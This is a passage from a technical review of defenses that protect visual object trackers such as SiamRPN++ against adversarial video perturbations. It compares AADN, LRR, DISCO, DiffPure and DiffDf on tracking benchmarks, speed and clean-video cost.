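| JPEG, quality 90 | 91.4 → 90.1 | 47.2 → 58.7 | 75.9 → 77.1 |

AADN did much better than gradient subtraction against both attacks, starting from nearly identical scores. Resizing, which needs no training, reduced performance on unattacked video about as much as AADN did and gained more under CSA (38.8 points, against 27.5 for AADN). AADN reached a higher score under the IoU Attack, but that attack was weaker in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so the gains are not directly comparable. Testing both filters in one setup would settle whether a trained network is worth the trouble, which the paper on AADN gives no reason to assume.

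AADN compares better with adversarial training. On OTB100, using the search filter improves mean precision if CSA affects more than about 17% of videos. This break-even point is the same for the tracker that Chen and colleagues trained on CSA examples, although AADN was not trained on them. Under the IoU Attack, the break-even point is about 24% for AADN and 79% for the tracker trained on FGSM examples.

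### What the filters cost on clean video

The next table gives the scores and speed of SiamRPN++ on video that nobody has attacked.

| Filter | Success, OTB100 | EAO, VOT2018 | Success, LaSOT | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 0.352 | 0.496 | 107 |
| Template | 0.672 | 0.343 | 0.501 | 104 |
| Search region | 0.640 | 0.245 | 0.432 | 70 |
| Both | 0.644 | 0.248 | 0.455 | 68 |

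The template filter barely reduced tracking performance in these tests. The search filter lowered the success score by 0.055 on OTB100 and 0.064 on LaSOT, and it lowered EAO on VOT2018 by 30%. With the search filter, the tracker lost the object far more often on VOT2018 (the failure rate rose from 0.29 to 0.51), but most boxes were about as accurate as before (average overlap fell from 0.601 to 0.581).

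The real loss on VOT2018 may be larger, because Wu and colleagues may have taken the clean EAO from the wrong version of SiamRPN++. The baseline in the AADN paper has an EAO of 0.352 and an accuracy of 0.601. Jia and colleagues report the same accuracy for the ResNet-50 version but a clean EAO of 0.415, and they list an EAO of 0.352 for the version with the smaller AlexNet. If the correct baseline is 0.415, the search filter lowered EAO by 41% instead of 30%, and the template filter lowered it by 0.072 instead of a negligible 0.009. The results on OTB100 and LaSOT do not have this problem.

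On VOT2018, the search filter lowered EAO by 0.107 on clean video and raised it by 0.085 under CSA. Even with the lower baseline, it therefore improves average EAO only if CSA affects more than 56% of videos.

Filtering the template as well as the search region reduced the damage slightly on OTB100 and more clearly on LaSOT, where the score rose from 0.432 to 0.455. Wu and colleagues explain this in terms of the natural image manifold, the thin region that photographs occupy among all possible arrangements of pixel values, most of which look like static. In their account, AADN moves an image out of that region. Filtering only the search region would therefore make the tracker compare an image outside the manifold with a template inside it, while filtering both would put the two images in the same region again, so they match better.

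The template filter's results are hard to reconcile with this account. Using that filter alone should create the same mismatch in the opposite direction, but the LaSOT score rose by 0.005. The template filter may change its image less than the search filter does. The training also counts against the account, because each filter was trained with the other image unfiltered. The search filter was therefore trained to make images that match an unfiltered template, and the combination of two filtered images was new to the tracker. Wu and colleagues did not measure where the filtered images lie in the tracker's feature space. They could have compared the tracker's features for filtered and unfiltered patches of the same object, or trained the two filters together to see whether the clean loss shrank further.

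The difference in speed comes mainly from how often each filter runs. A tracker cuts out the template only once per video, so the template filter adds an average of 0.27 milliseconds per frame. The search filter has to process every frame and adds 4.94 milliseconds to the 9.35 that SiamRPN++ needs by itself. With the search filter, the tracker runs at 70 frames per second, which is still fast enough for a camera that records 30. If a drone's computer ran both networks at a third of this speed, the tracker alone would manage about 36 frames per second and the filtered one about 23, too slow for the same camera.

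Gradient subtraction takes more than 40 times as long as AADN's search filter, though Chen and colleagues timed it on a different graphics card.

### Moving the filter to other trackers

A filter that works with any tracker would remove the need to train one for each. Wu and colleagues put their search filter, without retraining, in front of three other trackers under the IoU Attack: SiamRPN, the predecessor of SiamRPN++; SiamMask, which also outlines the object's shape; and OCEAN, which predicts boxes without preset shapes.

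| Tracker | Success under attack | With AADN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (used in training) | 0.499 | 0.618 | 0.119 |
| SiamRPN | 0.490 | 0.517 | 0.027 |
| SiamMask | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.023 |
| OCEAN | 0.594 | 0.613 | 0.019 |

The gains for these three trackers are between a sixth and a quarter of the gain for SiamRPN++, although the paper calls the transfer excellent. The paper gives no clean scores for the three trackers, with or without the filter. If the filter lowers their scores on clean video as much as it lowered SiamRPN++'s on OTB100 (0.055), it would reduce their average score unless at least two thirds of the videos were under attack.

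The small gains are consistent with how AADN was trained. Its loss rewards any change that helps SiamRPN++, including changes that exploit peculiarities of that network. But a filter trained against one network can still work well with another, as the denoiser of Liao and colleagues did with a different classifier. Transfer may be harder in tracking because a tracker needs more precise features than a classifier. Training one filter against several trackers at once would make it harder for the filter to rely on any one tracker's peculiarities.

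## Rebuilding each frame from the frames before it

Blurring, resizing and AADN all process one image at a time. In a video, the last few frames usually show almost the same scene as the current one, so if an attack changes a pixel differently in each frame, the earlier frames can help recover its true color. LRR, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, uses earlier frames to rebuild the search region before the tracker receives it. It builds on a technique for enlarging photographs.

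### Predicting the color at any point

A digital image stores colors only at whole-number coordinates. Software that enlarges a photograph has to fill in the colors between them, usually by blending the nearest pixels in fixed proportions. Chen, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Learning Continuous Image Representation with Local Implicit Image Function*, trained a network to do this instead. An encoder computes a feature vector for every pixel. A small second network then computes the color at a point from the point's coordinates and the features around it. Researchers call this an implicit representation because it can produce the color at any coordinate without storing a fixed grid of colors.

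*DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) turned the technique into a defense for image classifiers by predicting a new color for every pixel of an attacked image. Its encoder represents each pixel with 64 numbers, and the second network uses the numbers from a 3-by-3 block of pixels to predict the color at the center. Training uses pairs of attacked and clean images and minimizes the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted and clean colors.

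Ho and Vasconcelos reason that an attack too small to notice doesn't change an image's overall structure. Their network, DISCO, therefore only has to learn what small patches of natural images look like, which is far easier than modeling whole images. It has 1.6 million parameters and needs only 50,000 training pairs.

On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 8 levels, DISCO raised a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, from 0% to 85.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 89.3%. These results are better than Liao and colleagues' experiments would suggest, since their pixel-trained denoiser gave no protection against attacks computed on the protected classifier. In both cases the attacks were computed without taking the defense into account, so the difference may come from the networks or from the size of the perturbations, which were twice as large in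 Liao and colleagues' tests.

DISCO's accuracy also depended on the attack used in training. When Ho and Vasconcelos trained it on FGSM examples instead of PGD examples, accuracy fell to 77.1% under AutoAttack and 84.1% on clean images. LRR trains only on FGSM examples, so training it on stronger attacks might improve it.

### Adding time

LRR has two parts, which Chen and colleagues train separately. STIR, short for spatial-temporal implicit representation, predicts the color at any point in space and time. A resampling network then selects the point from which each pixel of the rebuilt frame takes its color.

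A point $p=(x,y,\tau)$ has two coordinates in the image and one in time. The most direct way to predict its color from its neighbors is

$$\hat V(p)=\sum_{q\in\mathcal N_p}\omega_q\,f_\theta\big(z_q,\mathrm{dist}(p,q)\big)$$

Here $z_q$ holds the features of a neighboring pixel $q$, and $f_\theta$ is a small network that predicts the color at $p$ from that neighbor alone. The weights $\omega_q$ combine the predictions and are larger for nearer neighbors. With a block of $K\times K$ positions in each of $N$ frames, $f_\theta$ runs $NK^2$ times for every pixel, or 45 times for a 3-by-3 block and five frames.

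STIR saves computation by splitting the work into two stages. For each neighboring position, the spatial stage joins the features from all $N$ frames and predicts $N$ colors for the point, one per frame. The temporal stage combines these colors into a single color for time $\tau$. This reduces the number of runs from $NK^2$ to $K^2+N$, or from 45 to 14 in the example. Computation falls by a smaller proportion, because each run of the spatial stage handles features from five frames at once.

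A drawback of the split is that the temporal stage cannot determine whether an earlier color came from the object or from background that the object has since covered, because it receives only colors and distances in time, not features. The spatial stage has to make any such comparison between frames.

### Shifting the sampling points

STIR could simply predict a color at each original pixel position. LRR instead moves every position $\bar p$ by a small predicted offset $\Delta p$:

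$$\hat I_t(\bar p)=\mathrm{STIR}(\bar p+\Delta p)$$

In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) had tested such shifts on image classifiers. In one of their simplest experiments, they moved every sampling point 1.5 pixels horizontally and vertically, to a point midway between four pixels. Blending those four pixels raised accuracy on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack from 0% to 42.3%. Using the color of only one of them, which just moves the picture, gave 0.9%. The protection therefore came from mixing neighboring pixels, much as a mild blur does. Shifting each pixel by a different random distance was worse, because it scrambled the image and reduced clean accuracy from 94.8% to 53.8%.

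Cao and colleagues then trained a network to choose the shifts from the content of each image. In *ResampleTrack*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied learned shifts to tracking, one frame at a time, and tested them against six attacks. LRR, which shares authors with both papers, also gives the resampling network a word for the object.

To find that word, LRR runs the template through CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with CLIP's text embeddings for a list of categories, such as "car" or "dog". It keeps the closest text embedding and joins it to the features of every pixel in the current frame. A convolutional network turns these combined features into three offsets per pixel, two in space and one in time.

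An attack can distort the features used in a direct comparison of the frame with the template. The text embedding Chen and colleagues use instead changes only if a different category becomes the closest match. But a word describes a category, so "person" doesn't help tell one runner from another.

### Training on attacked sequences

Chen and colleagues train the networks on about 490,000 pairs, each with a short sequence and a template. The sequence is five consecutive frames from a video, and the template comes from another frame of the same video. For still images, they imitate motion by shifting the picture at random. They perturb the sequence with FGSM, computed on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, and train the networks to reproduce the clean last frame.

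The only training loss is the L1 difference in pixels. Chen and colleagues also tried a term that pulls the rebuilt frame's features toward the template's, but it brought no clear benefit. Unlike AADN's training, this training uses the tracker's own loss only to generate the perturbations.

### Results on SiamRPN++

The table gives results for the ResNet-50 version. Each cell shows the score with no defense, with DISCO and with LRR. Precision is in percent.

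| Attack | Precision, OTB100 | EAO, VOT2019 | Precision, UAV123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 / 86.0 / 87.8 | 0.277 / 0.249 / 0.262 | 79.5 / 79.1 / 79.3 |
| RTAA | 32.7 / 86.3 / 86.9 | 0.080 / 0.244 / 0.255 | 41.2 / 76.8 / 77.7 |
| IoU Attack | 75.9 / 78.6 / 85.3 | 0.153 / 0.190 / 0.217 | 70.5 / 75.9 / 78.6 |
| CSA | 47.2 / 83.6 / 89.4 | 0.089 / 0.204 / 0.237 | 46.5 / 77.7 / 81.8 |
| SPARK | 69.8 / 85.7 / 89.3 | 0.079 / 0.248 / 0.269 | 40.8 / 76.0 / 79.3 |

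LRR beat DISCO in all 15 cases, although by only 0.6 points under RTAA on OTB100. No fine-tuned version of this tracker exceeded 53.5% in that test. DISCO's advantage over simpler filters is less clear. Resizing to a ratio of 0.6 did slightly better than DISCO on OTB100 under the IoU Attack, CSA and SPARK, and much worse only under RTAA. LRR beat resizing under all four attacks. As with resizing, LRR and DISCO might both score lower under a full-strength RTAA.

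With LRR, the tracker did better on OTB100 under the CSA and SPARK attacks than on clean video. One possible reason is that LRR was trained only on attacked sequences, so it may correct clean frames for a perturbation that isn't there. Adding clean sequences to the training data would test this and might recover some of the 3.6 points that LRR loses on clean video.

The introduction to Chen and colleagues' LRR paper overstates one result. It gives an EAO of 0.283 under SPARK on VOT2019, higher than the undefended tracker's 0.277 on clean video. The paper's results table gives 0.269, slightly below the clean-video score.

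On OTB100, LRR raises mean precision if CSA affects more than about 8% of videos, or if the IoU Attack affects more than about 28%. The thresholds for AADN's search filter are 17% and 24%, though AADN faced a stronger IoU Attack. LRR's clearest advantage over AADN is on the VOT benchmarks. LRR raises average EAO on VOT2019 if CSA affects more than about 9% of videos, while AADN's threshold on VOT2018 is at least 56%.

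LRR also worked well on the MobileNetV2 version of SiamRPN++, even though its training perturbations came from the ResNet-50 version. With LRR, precision on OTB100 was between 82.1% and 85.4% under the four attacks, compared with 85.5% for the undefended tracker on clean video. Under the IoU Attack, LRR added 14.3 points, more than it did for the ResNet-50 tracker. On clean VOT2019 video, LRR lowered EAO from 0.267 to 0.240, while DISCO lowered it to 0.175.

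### Larger collections and a transformer tracker

Chen and colleagues tested the same trained defense on LaSOT, the 511 varied videos of TrackingNet, and NFS, a set of 100 videos from a high-speed camera. NFS is available at 30 and 240 frames per second. The table gives the ResNet-50 tracker's precision in percent, without and with LRR.

| Videos | No attack | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
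| LaSOT | 48.8 → 48.7 | 20.5 → 46.3 | 39.6 → 46.5 | 17.5 → 45.3 | 19.6 → 48.5 |
| NFS, 30 fps | 59.9 → 56.0 | 22.4 → 56.5 | 42.0 → 55.5 | 19.6 → 58.0 | 40.5 → 59.3 |
| NFS, 240 fps | 71.2 → 69.9 | 37.4 → 69.6 | 65.3 → 67.8 | 33.5 → 70.5 | 16.2 → 70.6 |
| TrackingNet | 69.4 → 67.7 | 13.9 → 65.7 | 61.9 → 65.9 | 39.7 → 66.5 | 29.6 → 55.1 |

On LaSOT's long videos, LRR barely lowered the tracker's score when there was no attack and kept it within 3.4 points of its clean score under every attack. The exception in the table, which Chen and colleagues do not explain, is SPARK on TrackingNet, where the defended tracker remained 12.6 points below its clean score. The MobileNetV2 tracker had a similar gap of 9.8 points.

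They also tested ToMP-50, a tracker that uses a transformer to build its model of the object. On OTB100, RTAA lowered its precision from 90.1% to 61.8%, and LRR restored it to 90.0%. On VOT2019, EAO fell from 0.556 to 0.337 under attack and rose to 0.552 with LRR. On UAV123, precision fell from 88.2% to 58.5% and rose to 88.0%. On clean video, LRR lowered precision by at most 0.4 points and EAO by at most 0.009.

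That is almost complete recovery, but from only one attack, which damaged ToMP-50 less than it damaged SiamRPN++. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they computed the perturbations on ToMP-50 or on another tracker. They say they adapted LRR to ToMP-50 but do not explain what they changed, so it is also unclear whether the defense needed new training.

Their appendix compares LRR with one other defense designed for trackers, gradient subtraction. LRR scored higher on all four benchmarks in the comparison, both on clean video and under each of the four attacks. On the 30-frame version of NFS, gradient subtraction lowered precision under CSA from 19.6% to 13.1%, while LRR raised it to 58.0%. Unsuitable settings for gradient subtraction may explain part of the gap, as in this team's other tests of it.

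### How much the earlier frames help

To measure how much earlier frames help, Chen and colleagues trained five versions of STIR, with one to five input frames, and tested them without the resampling network. The next table compares the one-frame and five-frame versions on the ResNet-50 tracker.

| Attack | Precision, OTB100 | Change | EAO, VOT2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 → 88.1 | +1.6 | 0.237 → 0.268 | +0.031 |
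| RTAA | 84.9 → 85.9 | +1.0 | 0.240 → 0.247 | +0.007 |
| IoU Attack | 78.7 → 84.0 | +5.3 | 0.190 → 0.213 | +0.023 |
| CSA | 82.6 → 85.9 | +3.3 | 0.203 → 0.219 | +0.016 |
| SPARK | 85.5 → 87.7 | +2.2 | 0.245 → 0.256 | +0.011 |

Under RTAA, the one-frame version of STIR raised precision on OTB100 by 52.2 points over the undefended tracker, and adding four more frames raised it by only one more point. Earlier frames mattered most under the IoU Attack, where they accounted for about two thirds of STIR's total gain.

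Extra frames also helped on clean video. On VOT2019, the improvement was larger on clean video than under any of the attacks. On OTB100, only the IoU Attack, CSA and SPARK showed a larger improvement than clean video. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rebuilding the picture more accurately in general, which partly offsets the loss of detail in a one-frame reconstruction.

Earlier frames can help remove a perturbation when it varies from frame to frame, as a simple average shows. Suppose a pixel's true value is 100, the current frame has 108, and the four earlier frames have 92, 108, 92 and 100. The average of all five is 100. If the attack instead adds the same 8 levels to every frame, the average stays at 108. STIR is more flexible than an average, but it also gets little new information from five frames with the same error.

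RTAA starts each frame from the previous frame's perturbation, which may be why extra frames helped least against it. SPARK also reuses its perturbations and showed the next smallest gain, while CSA generates a new perturbation for each frame. The IoU Attack also carries noise forward but showed a large gain, probably because the one-frame version left more damage to repair. That version's precision was 7.8 points below its clean score under the IoU Attack, compared with 1.6 points under RTAA.

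Precision under all four attacks was highest with five frames, the longest sequence tested. Longer sequences might help a little more, but they would require more computation and include older, less similar frames.

### What the word added

Without the text embedding, the resampling network added only 0.1 to 0.4 points to STIR's precision on OTB100 under attack with the ResNet-50 tracker. Adding the text raised precision by a further 0.8 points under RTAA, 0.9 under the IoU Attack, 3.4 under CSA and 1.5 under SPARK, but lowered it by 0.3 on clean video. On the MobileNetV2 tracker, the text added 0.9 to 3.1 points under attack.

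Text had a less consistent effect on EAO. For the ResNet-50 tracker on VOT2019, it raised EAO from 0.222 to 0.237 under CSA but lowered it from 0.219 to 0.217 under the IoU Attack. In Chen and colleagues' table, resampling without text had an EAO of 0.151 for the MobileNetV2 tracker under the IoU Attack on VOT2019, below STIR's 0.163. This contradicts their claim that resampling improves on both STIR and DISCO for every dataset and attack, with or without text.

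In one attacked frame from Chen and colleagues, the predicted box overlapped the true one by 58% without text and 91% with it. They believe the text makes the network emphasize the object. They did not test a wrong word, so the experiments do not establish that the network uses the word's meaning. Giving it the embedding for "dog" while it tracks a car would show whether the right category matters or any extra input would work.

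### Time per frame

STIR takes 34 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, and the full LRR takes 39. Chen and colleagues convert this to about 25 frames per second, but that is the speed of the defense alone. The ResNet-50 tracker needs another 16 milliseconds, so the whole system runs at

$$\frac{1000}{39+16}\approx 18$$

frames per second. The smaller MobileNetV2 tracker raises this only to 19. A camera recording 30 frames per second would deliver two frames in every five that the system could not process.

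A second graphics card would not solve this, because LRR and the tracker each need the other's output and so cannot run in parallel. To save time, LRR rebuilds only the search region, whose location depends on the box the tracker predicted in the previous frame. The tracker then needs the rebuilt region to process the current frame. Rebuilding the entire image would remove LRR's dependence on the tracker but take much longer.

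Chen and colleagues suggest skipping the defense on some frames, based on how much the target's box overlaps the previous one. They report that this could skip the defense on 25% of frames while keeping the overlap at 85% or higher. The average time per frame would fall to about 45 milliseconds, or 22 frames per second. A high overlap doesn't prove that a frame is safe, because moving a 60-pixel-wide box sideways by 4 pixels still leaves an overlap of 88%, and such small errors add up.

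LRR is still more than five times as fast as gradient subtraction. AADN's search filter is about eight times as fast as LRR, though it was timed on a different graphics card. Chen and colleagues do not report times for DISCO or the one-frame version of STIR, so it is unclear how much of the 34 milliseconds comes from using the earlier frames.

### Fast motion and attacked history

STIR joins features from the same position in every frame and has no separate step that follows moving objects. Suppose an object with a true value of 100 reached a pixel one frame ago. The current and previous frames might show 108 and 92 there, while the three older frames show background with a value of 40. A plain average of the five would be 64, far below the true value. STIR can learn to give less weight to frames that do not match, but then it has fewer frames to work with.

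How often this happens depends on how LRR crops the earlier frames, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. Cropping the same area from all five would keep a still background aligned but not a moving object. Cropping each frame around its own predicted box would keep the object roughly aligned until the tracker began to drift, which is when the earlier frames would be most useful.

The two versions of NFS provide a rough test of whether motion is a problem, because objects move about eight times as far between frames at 30 frames per second as at 240. On clean video, the ResNet-50 tracker lost 3.9 points with LRR at 30 frames per second and 1.3 at 240, as expected if motion were a problem. The MobileNetV2 tracker showed the opposite pattern, losing 1.4 points at 30 and 2.3 at 240. Comparing one-frame and five-frame STIR on these videos would be more informative, because it would separate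 the effect of earlier frames from the rest of the defense.

LRR normally works from past frames that have also been attacked. Its training perturbs whole sequences, and its formulas use the incoming frames rather than the ones it has already rebuilt. This keeps its errors from accumulating, but a lasting attack soon reaches every frame in the window. LRR should therefore do best when an attack has just begun and four clean frames are still available, though the tests do not cover attacks that switch on and off.

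Trackers with a longer memory face a related problem. *See No Evil* (2025) attacks trackers that follow every object matching a text description. Its digital perturbations lasted two frames against TransRMOT and five against TempRMOT, which has a long-term memory. Five frames would also fill LRR's window. Trackers based on SAM 2, a segmentation model that stores features from earlier frames, are also vulnerable. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), a weaker version of an attack left one such tracker's quality score at 0.742, and the full attack lowered it to 0.420. A defense acting on the memory raised the score only to 0.476, so most of the damage remained.

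LRR may also be weak against perturbations aimed at the tracker's features. In *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, Jia, Li and colleagues compared LRR with their own one-frame filter on drone video. The two performed similarly against attacks on the tracker's outputs, such as CSA and SPARK, but the filter did significantly better against an attack that pushes clean and perturbed features apart. This may be because the filter's training loss compares features and outputs as well as pixels, although this team was also testing its own method against a rival.

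Some attacks violate the assumptions behind local reconstruction. Chen and colleagues leave artificial motion blur to future work, and Ho and Vasconcelos list visible patches among the attacks they did not test. Inside a large patch, the attacker controls every pixel in a 3-by-3 block, and if the patch stays on the object, the previous four frames contain it too.

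## Purification with diffusion models and multi-stage denoisers

AADN and LRR learn to clean images by training on attacked ones, so they may work less well against attacks unlike those seen in training. A diffusion model can avoid this problem because it trains only on ordinary images, learning to remove random noise added to them.

### Adding noise to remove a perturbation

Diffusion models generate images using a network trained to predict the random noise mixed into pictures. The amount of noise in training ranges from almost none to enough to hide the picture completely. To create a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps.

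Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this process into DiffPure, a defense for image classifiers. DiffPure starts from the attacked image $x_a$ and adds a limited amount of noise:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. DiffPure stops adding noise at a small value $t^*$. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. Neither network needs retraining.

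On CIFAR10, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$ against perturbations of up to 8 levels. With the usual noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels, five times the largest change the attacker can make. Someone who knew a pixel's true value and had to guess from the noisy value whether the attacker had raised or lowered it by 8 levels would be right only about 57% of the time.

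The noise also hides small details of the real picture. Averaging over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels reduces 41 levels of noise to about 4, so the patch remains visible if it is 20 levels darker than its surroundings. In a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, the average noise is still about 20 levels, enough to hide the same contrast. The model can then only estimate what was there. This could be a serious problem for a tracker. In SiamRPN++'s search region, a square object is only about 64 pixels wide, so the marking that distinguishes it from a similar object may cover just a few pixels.

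Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with two theorems. The first proves that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases, which favors a large $t^*$. The second sets an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, which grows with $t^*$ and is smallest at zero, where DiffPure leaves the image unchanged. Researchers still have to find the best trade-off between the two by experiment. *LightPure* (2024) puts the useful range of $t^*$ at 7.5% to 15% of the full noising process, depending on the dataset.

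Raising DiffPure's diffusion time $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered a CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy on unattacked images from 91.0% to 89.0%. At $t^* = 0.1$, DiffPure raised accuracy from 0% to 89.6% under AutoAttack perturbations computed on the classifier alone.

Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time tasks. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, classifying one ImageNet picture took 0.06 seconds without the defense and 17 seconds with it at $t^*=0.15$. Chen and colleagues report about 26 seconds for one image of 256 by 256 pixels.

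### DiffPure on tracking video

Chen and colleagues also tried DiffPure on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, using 1, 10 and 50 steps instead of what they say is the default of 100. The table shows precision on OTB100 in percent, alongside their best all-round resizing result.

| Defense | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | – |
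| DiffPure, 1 step | 87.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 146 ms |
| DiffPure, 10 steps | 88.1 | 53.7 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 742 ms |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 88.2 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 3,391 ms |
| Resizing, 0.6 | 85.4 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 86.0 | not reported |

Shrinking the image and enlarging it again did at least as well as DiffPure under all three attacks, although it lowered clean precision by 2.8 points more than 50-step DiffPure. A camera recording 30 frames per second would deliver about 100 frames in the time 50-step DiffPure takes to clean one.

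Increasing the number of steps from 1 to 50 took 23 times as long and added only 0.3 to 1.9 points. Precision on clean video rose slightly, though it should fall if more steps mean more noise. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they varied the amount of noise or only the number of steps used to remove it. If one step meant one step's worth of noise, that noise would have a standard deviation of about one pixel intensity level, far too little to hide a perturbation. The benefit would then have to come from something else, such as a slight blur introduced by the network or by resizing the image to fit it. Running the same network without adding noise would show how much the noise contributes.

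The timings are also inconsistent. Each additional step took about 66 milliseconds, so 100 steps should take less than 7 seconds, not 26. The paper does not explain the difference. Even 7 seconds is far too slow for tracking.

Cleaning each frame separately may also make the tracker match details that were never in the video. DiffPure draws new random noise every time, so it can add slightly different details to two nearly identical frames, or to the template and the search region. *VideoPure* (2025), which studies video classifiers, likewise reports that image-based diffusion purifiers perform worse and are less efficient on video.

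### DiffDf, a diffusion defense built for tracking

*Towards effective and efficient adversarial defense with diffusion models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffDf as the first diffusion-based defense for trackers, although the DiffPure trial came a year earlier. DiffDf can clean the template, the search region or both before they reach the tracker, which is left unchanged.

DiffDf's network is a U-Net that halves the image's resolution four times and then restores it, while shortcut connections carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. The network also receives the current step number, encoded as a vector, so it can adjust to the amount of noise left. DiffDf resizes every input to 256 by 256 pixels.

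Unlike DiffPure, DiffDf trains on attacked images. Xu and colleagues took every tenth frame from GOT-10k, a collection of more than 10,000 videos, and made 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images using CSA and the IoU Attack. Training took about 13 hours on one graphics card. The training loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{noise}+L_{pixel}+5\,L_{semantic}+10\,L_{ssim}$$

The first part is the usual diffusion loss, the error in the predicted noise. The semantic loss compares a pretrained ResNet-50's features for the purified image and the clean original, similar to how Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser for classifiers. The structural loss uses SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two images.

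Xu and colleagues describe the pixel loss as the distance between the cleaned image and the clean original, but their formula again measures the error in the predicted noise. DiffDf adds its noise to the attacked image, so a network that predicted this noise perfectly would restore the attacked image, perturbation included. If the formulas are correct, only the semantic and structural losses push the result toward the clean image.

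The paper's test suggests that the description is right and the formula is wrong. On VOT2018, with CSA perturbing the search region, SiamRPN++ had an EAO of 0.090. DiffDf raised it to 0.302 without the semantic and structural losses, 0.318 with the semantic loss, 0.320 with the structural loss, and 0.332 with both. The version without either loss provided almost 90% of the total gain, which would be surprising if its training had rewarded it for restoring the perturbation. However, adding and removing noise may have destroyed much of the perturbation regardless of what the network had learned.

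### Results under the cooling-shrinking attack

The next table gives SiamRPN++'s scores under CSA, first without DiffDf and then with it. OTB100 and LaSOT scores are success scores.

| Attacked image | OTB100 | EAO, VOT2018 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.374 | 0.496 |
| Template | 0.527 → 0.665 | 0.123 → 0.341 | 0.393 → 0.492 |
| Search region | 0.346 → 0.658 | 0.090 → 0.332 | 0.180 → 0.484 |
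| Both | 0.322 → 0.656 | 0.073 → 0.305 | 0.168 → 0.466 |

When CSA perturbed the search region, DiffDf recovered 89% of the lost success score on OTB100 and 96% on LaSOT. AADN's filter recovered much less in the same setting, raising the LaSOT score from 0.180 to only 0.359. On VOT2018, DiffDf reduced the number of failures from 311 to 63, close to the 59 on clean video. EAO recovered less fully, partly because the boxes were less accurate, with an average overlap of 0.577 compared with 0.609 without an attack.

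(For the template attack on VOT2018, Xu and colleagues list an undefended failure rate of 1.147, which supports the suspicion that the AADN paper swapped its two rates.)

Xu and colleagues compare DiffDf only with two simple filters, and only when CSA perturbs the template. The attacked tracker had an EAO of 0.123. Gaussian blur raised it to 0.195, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, raised it to 0.182, and DiffDf raised it to 0.341. Xu and colleagues do not give the strength of either filter. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.279 for AADN's template filter in the same test.

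Several papers tested SiamRPN++ with CSA on the search region, which allows a broader comparison of precision on OTB100. The undefended scores, shown first, are within two points of each other. The times were measured on different graphics cards.

| Defense | Precision under CSA, % | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient subtraction | 48.9 → 58.8 | 215 ms |
| AADN | 49.1 → 76.6 | 5 ms |
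| DISCO | 47.2 → 83.6 | not reported |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 47.2 → 84.3 | 3,391 ms |
| DiffDf | 48.6 → 85.7 | 4 ms |
| Resizing, 0.6 | 47.2 → 86.0 | not reported |
| LRR | 47.2 → 89.4 | 39 ms |

DiffDf did no better here than resizing and worse than LRR, even though it was trained on CSA examples. LRR was trained only on FGSM examples, and resizing involves no training.

This advantage makes DiffDf's results hard to generalize. The SiamRPN++ that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on CSA examples likewise gained much more under CSA than under other attacks. DiffDf was also trained on the IoU Attack, but Xu and colleagues report no benchmark scores for that attack, only an example of the tracker's response map. They did not test attacks absent from the training data, such as RTAA or SPARK.

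The preprint also gives no scores for DiffDf on unattacked video, so its break-even point can't be calculated. Xu and colleagues say that the combined losses protect clean performance, but their closest evidence is one video in which the defended tracker, under attack, followed the object more closely than the undefended tracker did without an attack. On VOT2018, the defended tracker under a template attack had a lower overall EAO than the unattacked, undefended tracker, but it scored 31% higher in scenes where the object's motion changed. These results raise the possibility that DiffDf sometimes helps on clean video, but a direct test would be easy and much more informative.

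On LaSOT, with CSA attacking the search region, DiffDf also raised the success scores of two other trackers, DaSiamRPN from 0.400 to 0.451 and DiMP50 from 0.492 to 0.541. This was an easier test, at least for DiMP50, because the attack did limited damage. DiMP scored 0.560 on clean LaSOT video in tests by Jia and colleagues. DiffDf's training does not use the tracker's own loss, so it has less opportunity than AADN to fit the peculiarities of one tracker.

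### How DiffDf reaches 34 frames per second

The reported speed of 34 frames per second includes the time taken to generate the CSA attack. SiamRPN++ alone ran at 60.6 frames per second, or 16.5 milliseconds per frame. The attack generator added 9.1 milliseconds, which lowered the speed to 39.1 frames per second, and DiffDf added another 3.8 milliseconds. A real defender would not have to run the attack, so these timings imply about 49 frames per second for the tracker and DiffDf together.

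DiffDf is very fast for a diffusion model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one additional step of DiffPure took 66 milliseconds, about 17 times as long as DiffDf's whole cleaning process. Xu and colleagues attribute DiffDf's speed to a compressed U-Net and a scheduling mechanism. They describe noise levels up to step 1,000 in training but do not say how many steps DiffDf takes in use. Their introduction mentions an analysis of the number of steps, but the preprint contains no results from that analysis.

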